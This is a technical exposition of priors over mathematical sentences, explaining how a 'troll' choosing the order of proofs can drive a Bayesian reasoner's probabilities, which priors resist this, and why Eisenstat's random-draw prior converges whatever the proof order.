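Suppose P(□(x → y) | ◊x) were above 1/2 for every theorem y. For a refutable sentence c, "not c" is a theorem, so P(□(x → not c) | ◊x) would be above 1/2 and P(□(x → c) | ◊x) would be below 1/2. Comparing this probability with 1/2 would then separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which no algorithm can do. So the probability is at most 1/2 for some theorem y. Where an algorithm can't compare a probability with 1/2 exactly, the same rounding as for the simpler reasoner gives a bound of 7/12 instead.

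Theorem 1 therefore holds for every computable, GLS-coherent and weakly non-dogmatic prior. If P(◊x) is strictly between 0 and 1, there is a theorem t such that conditioning on □t at least halves the odds of ◊x. The updated assignment meets the same conditions, so the troll can repeat the step. If P(◊x) reaches 0, the troll cannot lower it further.

Two corollaries extend the result from ◊x to x. GLS proves □(not x) → not x, and therefore x → ◊x, so P(x) can never exceed P(◊x). Driving P(◊x) towards 0 drives P(x) towards 0 as well. The same argument applied to "not x" drives P(x) towards 1.

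Let x be "set theory is consistent", where set theory means the usual Zermelo-Fraenkel axioms. Suppose the reasoner gives ◊x a probability of 11/16, the value from the six-slip lottery, and gives each true sum, such as 1 + 1 = 2, the same chance of being irrefutable, independently of everything else. One sum isn't enough to halve the odds, so the troll uses a new pair of sums each time. The conjunction of a pair has at most a 121/256 chance of being irrefutable, or about 0.47. Learning the first theorem, "if set theory is consistent, then 1 + 1 = 2 and 1 + 2 = 3", lowers the odds of ◊x from 11:5 to at most about 5.2:5. After ten such theorems, the probability of ◊x is at most about 0.12%, and so is the probability that set theory is consistent.

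This reasoner reaches a stranger conclusion than one that conditions on the theorems themselves. It becomes almost certain that PA *refutes* the consistency of set theory, because a refutation would explain why so many implications from that sentence are provable.

### Which sentences the troll can push

The troll can lower the probability of x if the reasoner is unsure whether PA refutes x, meaning that P(□(not x)) is strictly between 0 and 1. It can raise the probability of x if the reasoner is unsure whether PA proves x, meaning that P(□x) is strictly between 0 and 1. These are the conditions of Corollaries 1 and 2. Under Demski's prior, the first condition fails only when GLS proves or refutes □(not x), and the second only when GLS proves or refutes □x.

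The troll cannot change the probability that PA is consistent. The sentence "PA does not prove ⊥" is a theorem of GLS, so it has probability 1 from the start. A reasoner that conditioned on the theorems themselves could become almost certain that the same sentence was false. The protection comes entirely from the built-in trust in PA, and it extends only to statements that GLS can express and settle.

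The consistency of set theory is a mixed case, and the details are again derived here. The reasoner initially treats this sentence as a single letter, so the troll can push its probability either way. But PA proves that if set theory is consistent, so is PA. Once the reasoner learns that this implication is provable, it can rule out a proof in PA that set theory is consistent, because such a proof would yield a proof in PA that PA is consistent, which GLS excludes. P(□x) then falls to 0, and Corollary 2 no longer applies. Corollary 1 still applies, however many theorems the reasoner has seen, because if set theory is consistent, no finite collection of facts about PA's proofs, even combined with GLS, rules out a proof in PA that set theory is inconsistent.

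Demski's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Let q be a sentence that the troll can push, and let z be "PA is consistent, and either q is true or PA proves its own inconsistency". GLS proves that z is undecidable. A proof of z would prove that PA is consistent. A refutation of z would prove that if PA is consistent, it does not prove its own inconsistency, and PA would then prove its own inconsistency by Löb's theorem. So P(□z) and P(□(not z)) are 0, and neither corollary applies. But GLS also proves that PA is consistent and does not prove its own inconsistency, so z is equivalent to q and has the same probability. The troll can therefore change the probability of z by pushing q, although the reasoner is certain that z is undecidable.

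### Sentences that swing forever

By Theorem 2, the troll can add theorems to any sequence of updates so that some sentence's probability does not converge. To do this, the troll needs a sentence that stays open. A sentence x is *open* at some stage if the reasoner still gives both □x and □(not x) a probability above zero. Both probabilities are then also below 1, because GLS does not allow x to be both provable and refutable. A sentence may be open at first and close later, as the set theory example shows.

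Demski argues that some sentences never close, meaning that the reasoner never gives probability 0 to □x or to □(not x). If every sentence eventually closed, an algorithm could classify any sentence x by waiting until one of these probabilities reached 0, then answering no if it was that of □x and yes if it was that of □(not x). If x is a theorem, the answer is yes, because a weakly non-dogmatic reasoner still gives □x positive probability after conditioning on other theorems. Similarly, if x is refutable, the answer is no. The algorithm would always halt and would separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which is impossible. So some sentence u stays open forever. If the list includes every theorem, u must be undecidable, since a proof or refutation would close it.

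The troll may not know which sentence u is, but it does not need to. At stage n, it takes the first n sentences that are still open and pushes each in turn below probability 1/n and then above 1 − 1/n. Every sentence that stays open is eventually among them, so its probability comes arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1 infinitely often. (Demski's version halves and doubles the odds of each sentence n times. Pushing to a fixed bound avoids having to track how an attack on one sentence disturbs the others.)

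This proof depends on testing whether a probability is exactly zero, and not every computable prior allows that. Suppose a number is 2^−n if a systematic search first finds a proof of some sentence at step n, and 0 if it never finds one. A program can compute this number to any accuracy by searching long enough, but deciding whether it is zero means deciding whether the sentence is a theorem. If the probabilities of □x and □(not x) behaved like this, the algorithm in Demski's argument might run forever without confirming a zero.

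For the prior Demski built, the test is computable. After the reasoner has conditioned on □t₁, …, □tₙ, a sentence has probability zero exactly when GLS refutes it together with those statements, and GLS is decidable. The argument therefore works for this prior and for any other whose zero-probability sentences an algorithm can recognise. For the remaining GLS-coherent priors, Theorem 1 and its corollaries still hold, but this proof of Theorem 2 does not work.

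### Endorsing plans without sharing beliefs

Demski wrote in the post on trolls that the success of the approach would depend entirely on the argument about earlier and later selves. He withdrew much of that argument in a follow-up.

One of Demski's objections is that the updates were not naturalistic. When an agent plans for the future, it imagines its later self having a proof of x. GLS-coherence specifies what the agent should believe if □x is true, but nothing in the prior connects □x with what the later self's theorem prover prints, so the agent can imagine having a proof while □x is false. A decision procedure would need a special rule connecting the prover's output to □x, and that rule would not automatically cover other provers. Demski doubted that GLS was needed once such a rule was in place.

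Demski's more basic objection is that he had confused two kinds of endorsement. *Bayes-endorsement* means that the later self's probabilities equal the earlier self's probabilities conditional on the evidence. *Plan-endorsement* means that if the earlier self supposes that the later self will hold certain beliefs, it considers the same plan best as the later self would. The decision problems require only plan-endorsement. Demski had assumed that if the two selves disagreed about probabilities, they would also disagree about plans in some situation.

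A condition he calls strong plan-endorsement shows why this doesn't follow. Let f be the later self's full set of probabilities. Under this condition, if the earlier self learned f, and learned that f gives a sentence probability p, it would adopt p for that sentence. This guarantees agreement about plans, but it guarantees Bayes-endorsement only if the earlier self can predict exactly how its later self will respond to the evidence.

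Suppose the earlier self knows which proofs will arrive, but the later self will also run a long calculation that the earlier self cannot carry out. The earlier self thinks the calculation is equally likely to put the probability of x at 0.9 or 0.3, and it would defer to either result. So conditional on the proofs alone, it gives x a probability of 0.6. The later self will hold 0.9 or 0.3, so Bayes-endorsement fails, yet the earlier self approves of whatever plan its later self makes. This is normal for reasoners with limited computation, because the later self has had more time to think.

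A reasoner can therefore update on proofs by a rule other than conditioning without its earlier self wanting to prevent it. Demski suggested that the ignorant prior could be very simple if it had strong plan-endorsement of a good rule for learning from proofs. Combining such a rule with updateless decisions remained a problem, and *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* lists the lack of updatelessness about computations as one of the two obstacles. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) returns to the question of when agents preserve their own properties over time. Löb's theorem had been a serious obstacle for agents that must prove their actions satisfactory, and the paper sketches positive results for agents that maximise expected utility instead.

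## Which proof orders keep the probability within bounds

A commenter on Demski's post on trolls asked what a theorem prover would have to do to keep the probability of an unprovable sentence within a range narrower than (0, 1). The troll's attack shows that some proof orders fail to do this, but it doesn't show whether a prover that isn't designed to mislead would avoid those orders.

### The condition on the running product

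For a reasoner that conditions on the theorems themselves, the odds formula gives an exact answer. Let T_n again be the conjunction of the first n theorems shown. Each theorem multiplies the odds of x by its likelihood ratio, and the product of the first n ratios simplifies to one fraction:

odds of x after n theorems = initial odds of x × P(T_n | x) / P(T_n | not x)

The probability of x stays bounded away from 0 and 1 exactly when this fraction, R_n, stays between two fixed positive numbers. If the initial odds are 1:1, for example, keeping R_n between 1/9 and 9 keeps the probability between 10% and 90%. Convergence to a probability strictly between 0 and 1 is a stronger condition, because it requires R_n to approach a single positive number.

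The numerator and the denominator both fall to 0, as they do for any computable, propositionally coherent assignment. The condition for keeping the probability within bounds is that the reasoner finds the theorems about equally surprising whether it assumes x or "not x". Its total log loss on the theorems grows without limit under either assumption, but the difference between the two totals has to stay bounded.

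The order in which a reasoner learns a finite batch of theorems stops mattering once it has learned them all, so a bad order does lasting damage only if it keeps postponing certain theorems.

### Following each implication with its partner

The reader also suggested that the probability of x would fluctuate but stay within a certain range if the prover always found a proof of "not x implies y" right after a proof of "x implies y". The troll lowers the probability of x by proving "x implies y" for theorems y. But "not x implies y" is also a theorem, and proving it raises the probability of x.

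The following check of the proposal is derived here. The first theorem multiplies the odds of x by P(y | x), and the second divides them by P(y | not x). Together the two theorems are equivalent to y, so the pair has the same effect as learning y:

net factor = P(y | x) / P(y | not x)

If the reasoner considers y irrelevant to x, the factor is 1. Under the coin-tossing assignment, if y is a new true sum each time, the probability of x alternates between 1/2 and 1/3.

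Suppose the reasoner gives each true sum probability 0.4 if x is true and 0.8 if x is false, independently of the other sums. From even odds, the first half of a pair lowers the probability of x to about 0.29, and the second half raises it only to 1/3. Each further pair halves the odds again, so after ten pairs the probability is 1/1025, as low as the troll got it without pairing. A prover that printed just the ten sums would have lowered it to the same value.

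Pairing therefore stops one of the troll's tricks but doesn't solve the underlying problem of how plain theorems affect the probability of x. If the reasoner's prior connects them to x in a lopsided way, a list of theorems can distort that probability as badly as a troll's list would, even if nobody chose it to mislead.

### One predictable order that defeats every prior

The troll in the original attack studies the reasoner's program to find theorems it doubts. Demski's follow-up post shows that a simpler troll can also succeed, and that skill at spotting patterns doesn't let a reasoner anticipate the next theorem and so barely update on it.

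Fix any list y₁, y₂, y₃, … of all the theorems of PA, such as the order in which a routine proof search finds them. The troll shows "x implies y₁", then "x implies y₂", and so on, without looking at the reasoner at all. By the same calculation as for a single implication,

odds of x after n implications = initial odds of x × P(y₁ and … and yₙ | x).

The last factor falls to 0, and so does the probability of x. The same list has this effect on every computable, propositionally coherent and weakly non-dogmatic reasoner that starts with a probability for x strictly between 0 and 1.

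Predicting the troll doesn't help, because the factor is also the product of the reasoner's successive forecasts. It is the probability of the first implication given x, times the probability of the second given x and the first, and so on. Even if the forecasts approach 1, their product may approach 0, as it does for 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, ...

The product could stay above zero only if the forecasts approached 1 fast enough, and the reasoner would then be giving all the theorems of PA together a positive probability. Demski concludes that anyone who tries to build pattern prediction into the prior must give up computability, coherence, or predictions strong enough to approach certainty on a consistent pattern.

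The troll's list omits the theorems y themselves. Including them could reverse the drop in x's probability, since a reasoner that knows y learns nothing from "x implies y". A small extension, derived here, covers lists that include every theorem of PA. Programs can be numbered, so the computable priors that give probability zero only where coherence requires it can be numbered too. At stage m, the troll shows enough implications to bring the probability of x below 1/m under each of the first m priors and keep it there after the next ordinary theorem. The troll then shows that theorem. The resulting list contains every theorem of PA, and each reasoner with one of these priors approaches certainty that x is false as it reads the list. The argument proves that such a list exists but does not provide a program that prints it.

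### Why all the theorems together have probability zero

The last argument depends on the fact that a computable, coherent prior gives probability zero to the theorems of PA taken all together. Otherwise, the probabilities after learning enough theorems would separate the theorems from the refutable sentences. The natural way to define the probability that infinitely many sentences all hold is as the limit of P(T_n). Lopez-Wild, in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, shows that every computable probability measure on a suitable space is countably additive, so for a computable reasoner this probability must equal that limit.

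Computability theorists knew that this probability is zero long before anyone applied the result to logical uncertainty. Bienvenu and Porter (2014), in *Deep Π⁰₁ Classes*, trace the background to a theorem of De Leeuw, Moore, Shannon and Shapiro, which Gerald Sacks proved independently. If a program with random coin tosses has a positive chance of producing one particular infinite sequence, then some program can produce that sequence without randomness.

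That theorem does not cover PA directly, because PA has many complete consistent extensions and a random process might produce a different one on each run. A random process can easily produce a member of a set that has no computable members. For example, an infinite sequence of coin tosses is non-computable with probability one. But Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare showed that no program with access to coin tosses has a positive probability of producing a complete consistent extension of PA, even if the program is allowed to get stuck on some runs. The probability-zero theorem is the special case for programs that almost never get stuck.

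The probability also falls at a computable rate. Bienvenu and Porter give a construction, which they credit to Leonid Levin and Frank Stephan, that is simpler for a single prior. Let D₁ be a program that obtains a copy of its own code, computes the reasoner's probability that D₁ returns "true", and then returns whichever answer the reasoner considers less likely. The computation finishes, so PA can prove what D₁ returned, and the reasoner gave that theorem a probability of at most 1/2, or 7/12 if the program has to round. D₂ does the same once the reasoner has learned D₁'s answer, and so on. The probability that the reasoner is right about the first n programs is then at most (7/12)ⁿ.

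In the full construction, the same computable function f works for every computable prior. For each prior, the chance that a random draw marks the first f(k) sentences consistently with PA is at most a constant times 2^−k, where only the constant depends on the prior. Choosing a different prior can therefore delay the decline by a fixed amount but cannot slow it in the long run.

Recursive inseparability also fills a gap in Demski's argument. He stated his result for reasoners that condition on provability, where the troll shows that "x implies y" is provable for each theorem y. The probability of ◊x goes to 0 only if the reasoner's joint probability for all these facts, given ◊x, falls to 0. Demski argued that it must, because otherwise the prior would have a positive chance of generating a complete and consistent theory. In his sketch, he infers "x is true" from "x is not refutable" without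 showing that x still has positive probability after the reasoner has learned all the implications.

The step is unnecessary because, given ◊x, PA proves at most one of "x implies y" and "x implies not y", as in the proof of Theorem 1. If the joint probability stayed above zero, after finitely many of these facts the reasoner would give "PA proves that x implies y" a probability of at least 3/4 for every theorem y and at most 1/4 for every refutable y. That would again separate the theorems from the refutable sentences.

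### Convergence theorems and typical data

Well-known convergence theorems in Bayesian statistics seem to contradict all this. The central one is Lévy's Upward Theorem. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2024) explain its Bayesian reading in *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth*. An agent repeatedly performs an experiment to estimate some quantity, and with probability one its estimates converge to the true value. If the experiments do not fully determine the quantity, a standard version of the theorem still guarantees that the estimates converge to some limit.

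The theorem applies to a reasoner learning from proofs if we treat the list of theorems as a series of questions: is t₁ true, is t₂ true, and so on. The reasoner's prior then assigns probability one to its probability for x converging as the answers come in. But the answers it actually receives will all be yes, and its prior assigns probability zero to that infinite sequence. Because the theorem allows exceptions of probability zero, it doesn't guarantee convergence in this case.

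In *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents* (2025), Huttegger and colleagues report that an agent with a computable prior is guaranteed to converge to the truth on exactly the algorithmically random data streams. These are the streams that pass every test an algorithm can carry out for being typical under the agent's prior. They use this result to defend Bayesian convergence theorems against sceptics. The defence has some force for an agent that observes coin tosses or the weather, because such an agent may reasonably expect its data to be typical.

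A stream of theorems is never typical in this sense. The weakest of the three standards of typicality in the 2024 paper, Kurtz randomness, requires a stream to belong to every set that has probability one and whose members a program can recognise from a finite part. The streams containing at least one "no" form such a set, because the reasoner is certain that one of the theorems on the list will turn out false, and a program can recognise a "no" when it appears. The actual stream contains none, so it fails even this weakest standard.

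Choosing another prior would not help, because Bienvenu and Porter prove that no complete consistent extension of PA is typical for any computable prior, even by this weakest standard. The convergence theorem therefore does not guarantee that the probability of x converges. The probability may still converge, since a particular quantity can do so along an untypical stream.

Other results, on the merging of opinions, give conditions under which agents with different priors come to agree as they see the same data. The priors must start close enough together. *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (2025) notes that the classical version of this requirement is absolute continuity, under which one agent cannot give positive probability to something the other gives probability zero. An ideal, PA-coherent reasoner and a computable one don't meet this requirement,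 because the ideal reasoner gives "all the theorems of PA are true" probability 1 and every computable reasoner gives it 0. The classical results therefore don't show that the two come to agree.

According to Zaffora Blando's *Pride and Probability*, the philosopher Gordon Belot charges Bayesian agents with being too proud because they believe in inductive success even when they are guaranteed to fail on a large collection of data streams. "Large" here has a topological meaning that does not depend on the prior. The complaint applies more strongly to a reasoner learning arithmetic, because the guarantee it trusts does not cover the only data it will ever see.

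### How a reasoner can mislead itself

Demski worried mainly about the reasoner's own prover, which can mislead the reasoner even without the padded implications that a troll uses. Every theorem in the following example, again derived here, is one that a logician might want to prove.

Let x be "set theory is consistent". We can get many theories weaker than set theory by starting with PA and repeatedly adding the axiom that the previous theory is consistent. Starting with set theory instead gives stronger theories. PA proves that if any of these theories is consistent, so are all the weaker ones. The coin-tossing assignment starts with a separate fair coin for the consistency of each theory, so it has to learn these connections.

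Suppose the prover has connected set theory with n weaker theories and m stronger ones. The theories now form a line from weakest to strongest, and the reasoner has ruled out every case in which a theory is consistent but a weaker one is not. That leaves n + m + 2 equally likely cases, one for each place where the line can change from consistent to inconsistent. Set theory is consistent in m + 1 of them, so its probability is (m + 1)/(n + m + 2).

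| Weaker theories connected | Stronger theories connected | Probability that set theory is consistent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 0 | 1/12, or about 0.08 |
| 10 | 10 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 99 | 100/111, or about 0.90 |
| 900 | 99 | 100/1001, or about 0.10 |

The reasoner's probability for set theory depends on which weaker and stronger theories its prover has explored, even though set theory itself stays the same. If the prover alternates between weaker and stronger theories, the probability converges to 1/2. If it takes two weaker theories for each stronger one, the probability converges to 1/3. If it alternates between long bursts of weaker theories and long bursts of stronger ones, with each burst reaching about nine times as many theories as the previous burst on the other side, the probability swings between about 0.1 and 0.9 forever.

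Randomising the order keeps the probability within bounds here. If a coin toss decides whether the next theory is weaker or stronger, the two counts stay nearly equal and the probability converges to 1/2. But randomising fails with other theorems. Suppose that for each new true sum y, a coin toss decides whether the prover shows "x implies y" or "not x implies y". Each theorem then halves or doubles the odds, so the odds follow a random walk. After a hundred theorems, they have reached 1000 to 1 in one direction or the other in more than a third of runs. If this continues forever, the probability comes arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1 infinitely often, even though the order favours neither side.

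A fast enough reasoner is safe from an outside troll because it has already proved y by the time the troll presents "x implies y". Demski accepts this defence provided the reasoner keeps to its own search order. If it tried to guess the troll's next theorem and prove it first, it would be letting the troll choose the order. But a reasoner that ignores the troll still depends on its own prover, so R_n must stay bounded for the theorems that this prover finds.

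Restricting the prover's computing power does not solve the problem either. Demski had hoped for a prior that only a troll with more computing power than the reasoner could mislead, but he thought such a result unlikely. The troll that puts "x implies" in front of every theorem needs hardly more computing power than an ordinary theorem prover, and it can still mislead a reasoner with vastly more, if the reasoner sees only what the troll shows it. A restriction strong enough to stop this troll would also stop the prover from listing theorems.

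Two other responses change the reasoner instead of the prover. The reasoner can model the source of the proofs, or it can give up conditioning, as logical inductors do. The guarantees for logical inductors hold for every proof order.

### Whether any order gives convergence

When Demski wrote his follow-up, he did not know whether any order of proofs would make the probabilities converge. For reasoners that condition on the theorems themselves, whether such an order exists depends on the prior, as two constructions derived here show.

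Under the coin-tossing assignment, some order makes the probability of "PA is consistent" converge to 1/2. To lower the odds slightly, the prover picks k true sums that it has not used before and proves that if PA is consistent, at least one of them is true. The reasoner gave this statement a probability of 1 − 2^−k if PA is consistent and 1 if it is not, so the proof multiplies the odds by 1 − 2^−k. With k = 10, they fall by about 0.1%. To raise the odds, the prover replaces "consistent" with "inconsistent" in the statement, which divides them by the same factor.

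The prover must also include every ordinary theorem t, and some of these would change the odds a lot. It can introduce such a theorem in instalments. It takes k unused equations, which have 2^k possible combinations of truth values, and for each combination it shows "either t is true or the equations do not have this combination". Each statement is a theorem because t is, and each rules out a small share of the cases in which t is false. After the last one, the reasoner is certain of t. If k is large enough, no instalment changes the odds by much, and the prover can correct the change after each one. By making the instalments smaller as it goes, it can include every theorem of PA while the odds converge to 1:1.

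The limit under this order reflects the prover's choice rather than any fact about arithmetic, since the prover could equally have moved the odds to 9:1 first and held them there. The order also controls the probability of only one sentence.

For other priors, no proof order keeps the probability within bounds. One such prior is built from pictures of arithmetic, each of which marks finitely many equations and quantified sentences true and all the rest false. The pictures are numbered, and the kth gets a weight proportional to 1/k!. This prior is computable and propositionally coherent, and it gives probability zero only where coherence requires, because any sentence that is true on some row of its truth table is true in some picture.

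Each picture marks all but finitely many true sums as false, so the theorems eventually refute every picture. Suppose the earliest surviving picture is number m. All the later pictures together have less than 1/m of its weight, so its probability is at least m/(m + 1). If it marks x true, the probability of x is also at least m/(m + 1). If it marks x false, the probability of x is at most 1/(m + 1). Whatever order the theorems come in, m grows without bound as they refute more pictures, so the probability of every undecidable sentence eventually leaves, for good, any range whose endpoints are strictly between 0 and 1.

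So no condition on the theorem prover alone can ensure that the probability stays within bounds. The prior also matters, and requiring it to be propositionally coherent is not enough. Neither construction shows whether the same is true for reasoners that condition on provability, which were Demski's main concern.

Since a computable reasoner cannot know every theorem, Mercier and colleagues suggest requiring only that it can draw a simple inference, so that P(B | A, A → B) = 1. Every propositionally coherent prior meets this requirement whenever the conditional probability is defined. This includes the prior built from pictures in the last example, under which the reasoner still becomes nearly certain about every undecidable sentence.

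## Treating the proofs seen as draws from a random sequence

In January 2018, Demski published a way to avoid the troll while keeping Bayesian conditioning. *An Untrollable Mathematician* credits it to Sam Eisenstat, a researcher at MIRI. Eisenstat's reasoner conditions on each theorem's position in the prover's output as well as on the theorem itself. For example, if a prover prints "x implies y" as its fifth theorem, the reasoner conditions on the fact that this sentence came fifth. With the right prior, every probability then converges whatever the proof order, and no undecidable sentence ends up at 0 or 1.

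The prior itself was almost the same as one Demski had described six years earlier.

### Random theories

In *Logical Prior Probability* (2012), Demski defined the probability of a sentence as the chance that it appears in a random theory. A simple grammar generates sentences at random, giving each a fixed sampling weight μ, which tends to be higher for shorter sentences. The process draws sentences and discards any that contradict those already kept, as in his later GLS-coherent prior, but it checks for contradictions using full first-order logic instead of GLS.

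The resulting probabilities obey the laws of logic. A sentence that logic alone can prove never contradicts anything, so it passes every check and comes up sooner or later with probability 1. If the process has kept A, and A implies B, then nothing it keeps afterwards can contradict B, so B comes up too.

No program can carry out this process, because no algorithm can always tell whether a set of sentences is free of contradictions. Demski's program approximates it by searching for contradictions for a limited time and allowing more time on each run. The fraction of runs that end with x instead of "not x" converges to the right probability, but nobody can tell how close it is at any stage.

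At a MIRI workshop in December 2013, researchers listed properties that a good prior should have. *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics* (Hahn, 2013) reports that one of them was that a sentence of length ℓ should have probability at least 2^−ℓ unless coherence forces it to be 0. Demski's prior has this property if μ gives each sentence of length ℓ a weight of 2^−ℓ. But this guarantee covers only the prior, and once the reasoner starts conditioning on theorems, a troll can push the probability of a sentence x far below μ(x).

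### Reading the draws as a list of proofs

Eisenstat made two changes. The first was to discard a sentence only if it *propositionally* contradicts the earlier ones, which a truth table can check. So the process may keep "1 + 1 = 3", or keep "for all x, x = x" and reject "for all y, y = y".

The second change is that Eisenstat treats the nth draw as the nth sentence the reasoner sees proved. In Demski's version, the order of the draws was only a device for generating a theory. When the prover prints its nth theorem tₙ, the reasoner conditions on the event "the nth draw is tₙ". Each of these events has positive probability as long as the theorems don't contradict one another, so the conditioning is defined.

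*All Mathematicians are Trollable* recounts that someone at MIRI suggested to Demski that trolling comes from ignoring where information comes from. A person who sees several red balls from a ball pit should draw different conclusions depending on whether someone picked them at random or for their colour. Demski had not found a good way to model a troll's choices. Eisenstat's prior models the source simply, as random draws with fixed weights. The prior's guarantees hold even when the source doesn't work this way, as with a troll or most theorem provers.

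Conditioning on the draws is also simple. If the first n draws are the theorems t₁, …, tₙ, the rest of the sequence comes from the same process, started with those theorems already kept. So the new probability of x is the chance that the process keeps x when started this way.

Although the post does not mention it, this removes the mismatch between conditioning on a theorem and adopting it as an axiom, which had troubled Demski and Garrabrant. In the earlier five-slip lottery, making x an axiom gave y a probability of 2/3, but conditioning on x gave 14/19. Conditioning on "the first slip drawn is x" also gives 2/3, because it excludes the runs that began with the slip "x and y". Under Eisenstat's prior, seeing a theorem always has the same effect as adopting it as an axiom.

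### Computing the probabilities

The probability that the sequence opens with t₁, …, tₙ is a product of n factors. Each factor is the weight of the next sentence divided by the total weight of all the sentences still allowed at that point:

P(t₁, …, tₙ) = μ(t₁)/Z₁ × … × μ(tₙ)/Zₙ

To estimate a total Z, a program goes through the sentences one by one, uses truth tables to check which are still allowed, and stops when the unchecked sentences have negligible weight.

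To compute the probability of x, the program follows the possible draws until they settle x, as with the GLS-coherent prior. If x and "not x" each have weight 0.1, the chance that x is still unsettled after 21 draws is less than 0.8²¹, which is under 1%.

*Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* (2018) says the key property of Eisenstat's prior is that either x or its negation has almost certainly appeared after a known number of draws. The draws in Demski's 2012 prior settle x just as quickly, but a program would need a halting oracle to simulate them, which is an imaginary device that determines whether any given program ever stops.

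The drawback is that the reasoner has to notice every propositional contradiction. A truth table doubles in size with each additional basic statement, so the checks soon become impractical. The prior also allows no uncertainty about hard propositional puzzles, although people and computers are plainly uncertain about them, as the same post observes.

### Bounds that hold in every proof order

Suppose the theorems seen so far propositionally imply neither x nor "not x". Then x might be the next draw. Its chance is at least μ(x), because discarding other sentences can only raise the chances of those that remain. If the process draws x, then x is true in that run. The probability of x is therefore at least μ(x). By the same argument, the probability of "not x" is at least μ(not x), so

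μ(x) ≤ P(x) ≤ 1 − μ(not x).

The proof assumes nothing about which theorems the reasoner has seen or in what order. If x and "not x" each have weight 0.1, no sequence of theorems can take the probability of x below 10% or above 90% while x is unsettled. An undecidable sentence always remains unsettled, because anything that follows propositionally from theorems of PA is also a theorem. The same bounds apply to a decidable sentence until the reasoner sees its proof or refutation, or until other theorems settle it propositionally.

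This is consistent with Garrabrant's proof that a troll can manipulate any computable, propositionally coherent and weakly non-dogmatic prior. Eisenstat's prior has all three properties, but the proof also assumes that the reasoner conditions on the bare sentence the troll shows it, which is no longer the case. A troll could still manipulate a reasoner that started with Eisenstat's prior and conditioned on bare sentences.

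Treating the proofs as random draws changes the likelihood ratio. If x is false, the sentence "x implies y" is certain to be true, so it counted as evidence against x whenever the reasoner doubted y. But the event "the fifth draw is 'x implies y'" is improbable whether x is true or false, since the fifth draw could have been any of a vast number of other sentences. The reasoner's total log loss on the list of theorems still grows without limit, but now at nearly the same rate whether x is true or false. The fraction R_n therefore stays bounded for every list of theorems, as it must to keep a probability within limits.

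### The troll's attack with limited weight

The following calculation, made for this report, compares the two rules. Let x be an undecidable sentence, and let x and "not x" each weigh 0.1. The remaining 0.8 is spread evenly over a thousand true sums y and their thousand negations, so each weighs 0.0004. The implications that the troll will show also need some weight, but this can be arbitrarily small. At the start, x has probability 1/2.

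The troll shows "x implies y" for one sum after another. After it has done this for a particular y, drawing "not y" rules out x, but drawing y has no effect on x. When the troll has gone through all thousand sums, three kinds of draw can settle x: x itself, with weight 0.1; "not x", also with weight 0.1; and the negation of any sum, with a total weight of 0.4. The probability that x comes first is

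0.1 / (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.4) = 1/6.

This is very slightly too low for a thousand sums, because if the process draws a particular y first, it can no longer draw "not y". With the same weight spread over more and more sums, the probability of x tends to exactly 1/6. Under plain conditioning, with the sums independent of x and of one another, the probability of x tends to 0.

| Implications shown | Probability of x, Eisenstat's prior | Probability of x, plain conditioning |
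|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | about 0.499 | 1/3 |
| 10 | about 0.49 | 1/1025 |
| 250 | about 1/3 | below 10^−75 |
| 500 | about 1/4 | below 10^−150 |
| 1,000 | about 1/6 | below 10^−300 |

If the prover later prints the sums themselves, their negations are no longer allowed, and x returns to 1/2. The troll cannot use those sums again. It could instead have lowered x to about 1/4 twice, using half of the sums each time and printing the first half before starting on the second, or to about 1/3 four times. Under Eisenstat's prior, even an infinite supply of sums has a finite total weight, and the troll uses some of it up each time. Plain conditioning has no such limit, since every new sum halves the odds again.

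### Why the probabilities converge

The bounds alone would allow x to swing between 10% and 90% forever. The post's proof that this doesn't happen is somewhat intricate, so the explanation below follows a reader's comment under *An Untrollable Mathematician* that gives a simpler version of the main step.

We can picture the process as an endless series of independent draws from μ, some of which it discards. The draws always follow the same weights, and the theorems seen so far affect only which draws it discards. The first draw of x determines whether x is kept. The process keeps x unless the earlier sentences already imply "not x".

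Now let F be a finite set of sentences that includes x and has nearly all the weight. For example, suppose x weighs 0.1 and F has more than 99.9% of the total. The sentences outside F then weigh less than 0.001 together, so the chance that one of them is drawn before x is less than 0.001/0.101, or just under 1%. In more than 99% of runs, therefore, every draw up to the first appearance of x comes from F, whatever theorems the reasoner has seen.

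In those runs, whether the process keeps x depends only on which combinations of truth values for the sentences in F are still possible. If F has k sentences, there are at most 2^k combinations. A new theorem can rule out some of them but never bring one back, so some theorem, at position N in the list, is the last to rule any out.

If we use the same series of draws to compute the reasoner's probabilities for x at any two times after N, the process makes the same choices and gives the same answer about x in every run where x comes up before all the outsiders. The two probabilities therefore differ by less than one percentage point. The same argument works for any tolerance ε. In the comment, F has weight above 1 − μ(x)·ε/2, so the chance that an outsider comes first is less than ε/2. The probability of x eventually varies by less than any given tolerance, so it converges.

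Demski's own version includes in F only sentences that the list of theorems will never settle. It then requires a second wait, until the list has settled nearly all the other sentences, by weight, so that they can no longer interfere. Putting nearly all the weight into F from the start avoids this wait.

Neither version relies on Lévy's Upward Theorem, which guarantees nothing about a real list of theorems. Under Eisenstat's prior, every sentence or its negation eventually appears in the list, including "PA is consistent". A real list of theorems never includes that sentence or its negation, but the sentence's probability still converges.

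The proof gives no way to calculate N. No algorithm can determine in general whether PA refutes a given combination of truth values for F, and so whether a later theorem will rule that combination out. The reasoner can compute its current probability for x to any accuracy, but not how close that probability is to its limit.

### The limit does not depend on the order

Suppose two provers print the same theorems in different orders. If one list eventually rules out a combination of truth values for F, so does the other, because a contradiction needs only finitely many theorems and both lists contain them all. Late enough in both lists, the same combinations remain, and the two reasoners' probabilities for x differ by less than ε. Since this holds for every ε, the limits are equal. A troll that delays the ordinary theorems and inserts thousands of irrelevant implications can change the probability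 of x along the way, but not its limit.

If the list includes every theorem of PA, the limit is PA-coherent, because each theorem has probability 1 once it appears. Any two undecidable sentences that PA proves equivalent have the same probability once the prover prints the equivalence. The prior only needs to respect propositional logic, because the theorems add the other constraints.

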